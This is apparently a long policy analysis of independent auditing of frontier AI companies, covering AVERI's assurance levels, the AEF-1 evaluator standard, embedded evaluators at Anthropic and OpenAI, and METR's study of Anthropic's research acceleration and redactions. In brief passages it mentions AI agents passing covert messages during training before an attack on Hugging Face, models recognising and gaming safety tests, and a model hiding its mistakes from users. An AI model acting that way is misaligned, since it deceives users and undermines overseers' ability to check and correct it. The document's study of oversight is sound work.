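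Evaluators are attractive targets because some of them have access to closely guarded material, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and AI companies' confidential training details. An evaluator that asks for deeper access therefore has to protect it nearly as well as the company would. This will matter more now that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let evaluators work inside them. Weak security gives a company a good reason to refuse access, and an excuse if it doesn't want to be examined. METR can afford security staff, but many smaller evaluators cannot, so strict security requirements could limit deep access to a few well-funded organisations.

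## AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum: standards for auditors

When Irregular's tests went wrong, no outside body had the job of inspecting Irregular. The think tank AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum are trying to set rules for evaluators, but neither can enforce them.

### Why Miles Brundage founded AVERI

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, researching policy and advising on how to prepare for AI as capable as people. He left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish, and time for problems that affect the whole industry. In Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he said he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and "they kind of write their own rules."

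He co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". These goals can conflict, because if every company suddenly needed an audit, auditors might rush out shallow ones to meet the demand.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people can support auditing whatever they think of AI's dangers. He says AI should get the outside scrutiny that other products get if it is an ordinary technology like electricity, and much more if it could kill everyone. This is a good argument for having audits, but it does not show how deep they should go. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary product might accept a limited check that someone worried about extinction would consider useless.

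By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the philanthropic funders Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, the campaign group Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. No donor provides more than half of the money, and none is a frontier AI company. However, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

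AVERI also accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, whereas METR refuses gifts from current employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but some of them probably also own shares that would gain value if audits reassured investors.

### Why audit a company instead of a model

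AVERI published its main proposal, a paper on frontier AI auditing, on the day it launched. In it, Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly assess the thing examined and still misjudge the danger. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

- The company shows the auditor a well-controlled product while a riskier model runs internally.
- It loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so people are no longer using the system the auditor tested.
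- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them once other software has split the job into many steps.
- The company protects its product well but the model itself badly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor checked.

The Hugging Face attack supports their case, because an auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would have missed the research model behind most of it.

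Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three things together: a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained computing use may point to a model that the company has not mentioned. Studying decision-making can help auditors judge how far to trust a document, because they learn who wrote it and under what pressure.

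The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is much wider than catastrophic risk. It may win auditing more supporters, but an auditor with a fixed budget would have less time for the most severe dangers, which are rare.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They are not safety ratings, since an auditor working at a high level could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

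| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Methods | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | No glaring problem in the system examined |
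| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Deeper access to the main systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and its internal workings; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company |
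| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice entry to buildings | Several independent teams; hardware inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to deceive |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. METR had some of the access AAL-2 requires when it assessed four companies that spring. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

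The levels differ most in how they deal with a dishonest company. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying and the samples are representative. AAL-3 exposes most concealment, provided the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company will take every chance to cheat. The authors think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

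Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because an auditor can check the documents a company provides but cannot easily establish that no others exist. Similarly, an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick without the auditor knowing. Under the proposal, if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

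All audits possible today therefore depend on companies being fairly honest. This is a serious limit for AVERI because Brundage wants audits partly to stop companies from gaining an advantage by cutting corners, and the companies most willing to cut corners are also the most likely to mislead a light audit.

### One safety claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its staff never use a new model until it has passed the company's tests for dangerous hacking ability, but some of its researchers have spent two months using a second model that nobody has tested.

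At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks. The company provides its newest model with the filters off, its written policy, the test report and a list of key staff. The auditor runs private hacking tests, gets results similar to the company's, and asks the head of safety who approves new models. Everything matches the policy, and the auditor truthfully reports finding no evidence that staff used the tested model too early. But the auditor never learns about the second model, and a reader could easily take the report as support for the company's whole claim.

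At AAL-4, the auditors start by accounting for all the company's computing power. For example, a company with 100,000 AI chips could run them for a total of 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If tamper-evident records account for 200 million, the missing 16 million equal about 7,400 chips running the whole time, enough to need an explanation. Repairs and idle machines might explain the gap. To check, the auditors visit the data centre unannounced, take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and offer staff a reward for reporting unrecorded use. They also compare the date each recorded model passed its tests with the date staff first used it.

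The auditors would then have a good chance of finding the second model, although they might miss it if it ran on someone else's computers. Brundage and colleagues admit that no verification system can rule out a completely new way of cheating. AAL-4 would also give several outside teams access to nearly everything valuable in the company. After the thefts and intrusions METR suffered in 2026, companies could reasonably ask whether auditors can keep such access secure.

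### The forum's standard and its open letter

Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. All are in the United States or Britain. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation.

AEF-1's access rules call for evaluators to have enough time to do the work and to choose their own methods instead of only confirming the company's. To protect independence, the standard bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Its transparency rules require evaluators to state who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and what limits on publication they accepted.

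SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows both the value and the weakness of these rules. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers know that the test was rushed because SecureBio followed the standard, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

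Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher on Apollo's board, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, the forum's members could jointly refuse to test a model unless they get a minimum amount of time. A company could still find an evaluator outside the forum, but it would have to explain why none of the best-known evaluators had agreed to test its model.

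AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when auditors should learn how a company trains its models, and whether they should study the material on the company's premises or on company-controlled laptops.

AEF-1 also shares a weakness with the companies' own safety policies, in that the people who must follow the rules wrote them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit that inspects American financial auditors. The new body would set standards with government approval, check auditors' work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To keep any one government or the industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from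 outside AI and auditing.

The forum has also published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside AI companies. The letter argues against choosing an evaluator that has other significant business with the company. An evaluator with a large consulting contract could lose far more than its evaluation fee by publishing an unwelcome finding. Accenture, which Anthropic appointed in September 2026, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

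Large consulting firms have staff and secure systems that small non-profits lack, so a ban would shrink an already small field. But the conflict of interest is serious enough that a company should have to show it could not find a suitable evaluator without one. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

### Who should pay

Evaluators now get most of their money from donations and from fees paid by AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model". At $1 million per audit, auditing five companies twice a year at AAL-2 would cost $10 million, less than METR alone received in contributions in 2024. Even if the real cost were several times higher, who controls the money would matter more than the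 amount.

Companies pay their own financial auditors. This works as well as it does because the law requires public companies to have an audit, large audit firms have many other clients, and the PCAOB can punish bad work. It still failed badly at the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron collapsed. AI evaluators have few possible clients, nobody inspects their work, and an AI company that dislikes its evaluator can often do without one. If AI companies simply paid their own evaluators, AI evaluation would have the main weakness of financial auditing without most of its safeguards.

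Donors do not have this conflict, but they can lose interest. They also choose which dangers get attention, and an evaluator may be reluctant to disappoint a donor who provides much of its income.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention as payers for audits because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This argument is good for ordinary accidents but much weaker for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $1 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster cost the insurer the same, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance suits losses from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm altogether.

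Business customers could refuse to buy AI that has not passed an audit, but they mainly want to know that a product will not delete their files or leak their data, and they have less reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. Some AI companies also sell very little. The paper's example is Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses. Investors could demand audits from such companies. Kahn suggests that public companies might face shareholder lawsuits if they skipped audits and something went wrong.

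Governments could pay for audits from taxes or charge AI companies a levy. A pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would rely on the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to bring together the first contributors. The advantage of a levy is that the companies bear the cost of the risks they create. But if their industry body also chose the evaluators, it could favour lenient ones. The best arrangement is probably a compulsory levy and an independent body that chooses each company's auditor. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the company it examined, even though the company's money paid for the work.

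Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a payment model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the field grew much larger. Meanwhile, commercial evaluation has been growing at Apollo, Irregular and other firms. Vals AI, for example, compares models on professional work in fields such as law and finance. Such firms add expertise the field badly needs, but their customers will mostly pay to learn whether AI works well, so their growth will not necessarily produce more tests for catastrophic risk.

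### Who gains from more audits

AVERI says it does not want to become a large auditor, although it plans some pilot audits with companies. It therefore has less to gain from compulsory audits than a firm that would sell them, but it could still gain donations and influence. The first recommendation in its paper is that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should fund studies of audit quality, and Brundage expects AVERI to do some of this work.

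Some of its donors have a more direct interest. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards for AI, and Brundage told Kahn that it values auditing as a way to check that companies meet them. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper. The paper recommends that governments, when buying AI, require frontier companies to have explicit insurance against AI-related risks, which could bring the AI Underwriting Company new customers. Bri Treece of Fathom, which wants laws on independent verification, co-wrote the paper and advises AVERI. Other co-authors work for METR, Apollo and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get more work if AI companies needed audits.

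These interests are a good reason to get a second opinion on the insurance proposal, but a weaker reason to doubt the general case for outside audits, since many of the paper's authors have no such stake. Several of the paper's proposals would also restrict auditors, including limits on their dependence on one client and an inspector who could end their right to practise. Brundage warns against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" for profit.

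But strict rules can also protect established firms. New auditors might struggle to get accredited, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small AI start-ups might give up on products because they could not manage even a light audit. The largest AI companies could afford audits much more easily, so they too could gain from a requirement that held back smaller rivals.

### Can anyone audit a risk that nobody can measure?

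Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection to the plan. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". She thinks outsiders may usefully serve as auditors and verifiers, but she does not think the science of loss of control is ready for this.

An auditor can only check a claim that is specific enough to be proven false. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague for this, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Models may do well on the companies' own tests only because training taught them to pass those tests. Estimates could also become outdated within months if AI systems start to improve AI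 very quickly.

Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. AI companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists with no stake in faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

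Brundage and colleagues concede part of this, writing that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague and that the field has no audit criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough.

Auditors can check many important facts without measuring the overall risk, which is the best reply to Cotra. An accountant can confirm that a company has the cash it reports without knowing whether it will go bankrupt. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a company switched off its filters, left some AI agents unmonitored, or trained a model in a way that makes its written reasoning misleading. METR's checklist led Anthropic to discover that it had been wrong about its own training, although nobody could measure the overall risk of sabotage. Auditors can also encourage companies to be precise by reporting claims that are too vague to check. If companies publish more evidence, as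 Cotra wants, someone still has to check that it is accurate.

This reply justifies auditing facts, but not certifying that a company is safe overall. Even if an AAL-4 audit proved that a company ran every test it promised, the tests could still be worthless because the models recognised them. The assurance levels address dishonesty by companies much more than the immaturity of the science. For now, auditors should report the facts they have verified separately from their opinion of the overall danger.

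The two sides also disagree about how much the public should see. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Cotra wants readers to have enough evidence to reach their own conclusions. Her approach makes it easier to expose a weak evaluator, but it depends on what companies allow evaluators to publish. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of its AI progress left readers in much the same position as a confidential audit would have.

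## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can stay long enough to find out which questions to ask, while an evaluator who visits for a few days mostly learns what the company thought to show. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators in, on different terms.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*) and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give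 outsiders similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

Letting in outside evaluators could make a company's promise to slow down more credible, because rivals have little reason to believe a promise that only insiders can check. But embedded evaluators do not slow development themselves, and may only end up telling the public that the company is going as fast as before.

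Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators, unlike visiting ones, could observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk directly to employees. This might have helped at OpenAI, where agents began leaving one another messages during training two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluation, but Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

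### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

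If Anthropic's managers keep something from the company's risk-assessment teams, METR probably won't see it either, unless an employee mentions it. An evaluator would particularly want to know about anything withheld in this way, because the teams can't assess a risk that is hidden from them.

Researchers and evaluators had worried that AI companies could influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to information. Anthropic's terms largely address this concern. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

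After an incident, legal privilege could prevent an evaluator from quoting the findings it would most want to include. Companies often run internal investigations through their lawyers, which can make the findings privileged.

METR can also explain publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This makes an unreasonable removal riskier for Anthropic, because METR can object publicly without revealing the information itself.

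Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without permission.
- At the highest tier, they have access close to an employee's. METR is so far the only one.

Oddly, the evaluators who know the fewest secrets have the least freedom to publish. The restriction on SecureBio is partly excusable, because a careless report on biological weapons could help someone make one. But Anthropic could prevent that with only a right to remove dangerous details. Requiring permission to publish also lets it block findings that are merely embarrassing.

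### How the terms compare with METR's own

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own approach to risk assessment. Under its transparency rule, METR can say whether a company removed anything from a report and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR applied this rule in its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November. Anthropic had broad rights to redact the study.

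| | Embedded team, from 15 October | Study published on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal tools | Internal data and documents from Anthropic, and about 15 interviews |
| Limits on access | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics |
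| What Anthropic can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some model details | Any non-public information |
| What METR can say about removals | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks this was justified | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

METR's rule ensures that readers know about redactions but does not limit how much can be redacted. Anthropic's redaction terms for the embedded team therefore protect readers better than METR's rule alone.

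It is less clear how Anthropic will apply those terms. Its October announcement gave computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly for commercial reasons, but news reports do not list either among the categories it can remove from the embedded team's reports. Anthropic may be reading the categories more broadly than their wording suggests, or METR may now be free to publish evidence that Anthropic would rather keep secret. The embedded team's first detailed report should make this clearer.

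### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair in one respect, which is that both kinds of examiner learn about a company by staying inside it. An examiner who sees a bank's decisions every week is harder to mislead than one who receives documents once a year.

But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can criticise a decision but not reverse it. METR does serve the public better in one respect, because it can publish its findings, whereas American bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential. Since METR has no legal power, it relies on publicity, which puts pressure on a company only if customers, investors or politicians respond.

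The team's small size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed.

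Six people working 250 days a year provide 1,500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI. METR can therefore pursue several questions in much more depth at Anthropic than it could at OpenAI, but Krell is right that it cannot check everything. A team this small could show that a particular safety claim is false, but not that nothing is wrong there. Its reports would be easier to interpret if they listed the areas it had not examined.

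METR would also struggle to repeat the arrangement elsewhere. Six companies promised in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Placing six people in each would take 36 staff, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

Evaluators who share an office with the people they evaluate may come to see problems as those people do, which is a good reason to rotate them. If evaluators use company computers, Anthropic could see what they read and draft, and its employees may not want to make complaints through the company's systems. Anthropic has good reason to insist on its own equipment after the theft and the accidental exposure of data at METR in 2026, but METR could still give employees a separate, private way to contact it.

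### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, four weeks before it announced METR's access. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they have aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, 40 times the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

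Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR, by contrast, was to use its own funding. Accenture presumably wants to earn back its investment, and the main customers for this service are AI developers. Accenture plans to take on other clients, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That would make it less dependent on any one of them, but it would still have reason to be an evaluator that developers like to hire.

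The larger conflict comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture would also give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment so far. The companies planned to develop products together for banks, hospitals and government bodies.

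Accenture has a much stronger incentive to find problems with Claude than to publish them. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude sometimes hid its mistakes from users, Accenture would want to know, because its clients could suffer, and it would have strong reason to tell Anthropic. But if it told the public, it would also have to explain to clients why it was installing Claude in their offices.

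Using Accenture at OpenAI instead would raise the same problem. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier to train its IT workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*.

On the day of Accenture's appointment, more than 100 researchers signed the open letter against choosing evaluators that have other significant business with an AI company. Accenture clearly fails this test. Anthropic later set out its own requirements, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a stronger case under these requirements, since it is a huge firm with many other clients and could survive without Anthropic. But an evaluator can be tempted to soften a finding even when its survival is not at stake.

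Accenture can supply people on a scale that METR cannot. It would be most useful for checking facts that leave little room for judgement, such as whether filters were switched on or staff followed the approval procedure. Evaluators with nothing to sell to Anthropic should make the judgements about catastrophic risk.

Critics including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, and point to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. That addresses direct payment but not social ties or gifts from investors, so the criticism is partly fair. However, Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much larger and easier to measure.

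### OpenAI's narrower agreement

Two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI acted on it by agreeing to the four-month pilot with Apollo Research. Apollo's team of six is the same size as METR's, but its access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods.

A narrow brief suits Apollo's small team, which is more likely to reach a clear answer if it tests a few specific claims. But evaluators often learn what matters only once they are inside the company. An agreement that lists models in advance could easily leave out one like the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo might not know it existed. A narrow brief also gives Apollo much less access than Altman promised when he said it would be similar to Anthropic's.

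Apollo also has commercial interests that METR lacks, including a product that competes with OpenAI's own monitoring. If OpenAI extends the pilot, the most useful change would be to let Apollo follow a lead to a model that is not on the list.

### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how AI is changing research at one company. METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, assessing whether AI was substantially speeding up AI development, because dangerous capabilities could then appear suddenly. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project had started well before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

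METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index of benchmark scores. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this index before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (index points gained per month since October 2025) ÷ (index points gained per month before)

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now rise by 19. At that rate, 12 months bring as much progress as about 23 months did before, with a confidence interval from 18 to 34 months.

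METR's overall judgement, which was more cautious, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At those rates, a year would bring as much progress as 16 to 36 months did in the earlier period. The range is wider than the confidence interval because METR also allowed for the possibility that the index measures progress poorly. Its researchers did not all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

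The result also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. At 1.1, a year would bring about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace, which is barely an acceleration. The 1.4 estimate might mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, in which case the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has.

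Anthropic's unreleased models make a large difference to METR's estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of them, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos. METR's access clearly gave it information that outsiders could not have worked out. But much of the argument depends on a few recent models, and a trend based on a few points can look steadier than it is.

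METR acknowledged other reasons for doubt. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. On the other hand, progress could speed up further if AI systems take over more research tasks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

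A company can also progress faster by increasing its computing power more quickly or hiring more people. METR examined training compute data and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the change. It also looked at staff numbers, improvements in training efficiency, and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

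Progress at 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate is an increase of 90%. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 72 percentage points, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its earlier rate without the extra help from AI. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025 and METR thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

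Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast.

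A 12-fold gain for individuals can coexist with only a 2-fold gain for the company. Suppose a research project takes 24 weeks, and AI makes the first half 12 times faster but does not help with the second, perhaps because researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. The first half now takes one week and the whole project 13, so the project is only about 1.8 times as fast. This example does not show that the staff's estimates were accurate.

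Employees told METR that AI mainly helped them with research and made few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

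The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that Anthropic has sped up. METR could measure the speed-up with index scores, but to work out AI's share of it, they had to estimate what would have happened at Anthropic without so much help from AI. The interviews are "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace, but also with somewhat smaller or larger effects.

One reason to take the results seriously is that they contradicted evaluators' expectations, even though evaluators who warn about AI have some incentive to find alarming ones. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

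### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included METR's detailed description of the data it had seen and its analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

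Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish added that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

The safety argument for redaction is serious. If AI development is dangerously fast, it would be foolish to publish instructions for speeding it up. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost any fact about its research, and here redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic was preparing that month to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

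Readers can check some of METR's work by testing Anthropic's released models on public benchmarks and seeing how fast the models have improved. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders will also be able to see whether they perform as well as METR's index implies. But readers cannot check the attribution to AI or the forecast about obstacles in the same way. METR said the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

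METR also relied heavily on Anthropic's help. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Working with them made sense because METR believed they knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this acceleration, but they are employees of the company METR was examining. A second evaluator who could read the full report would make the conclusion easier to trust without revealing anything to competitors.

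Some critics want elected officials to see it instead. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. A subpoena could give lawmakers more information, though Congress would have to keep the technical details secret. It might also make other companies less willing to let evaluators in voluntarily, but that would matter less if lawmakers made evaluation compulsory.

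### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a shorter review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concerns Anthropic's August report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

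These two judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should come well before the danger. The models could be speeding up research enough to require more caution without yet being capable of causing a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, saying after she read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that it looked as though Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

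Anthropic's public and private reports had also described the acceleration differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI's speed-up was significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

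Anthropic's public statement was defensible because its best estimate was below 2. But the statement left out the chance that the true figure was above 2, which made an uncertain result sound like a clear negative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An outsider could not have discovered this from the public version alone, and the discovery is one of the clearest benefits so far of giving an evaluator confidential documents.

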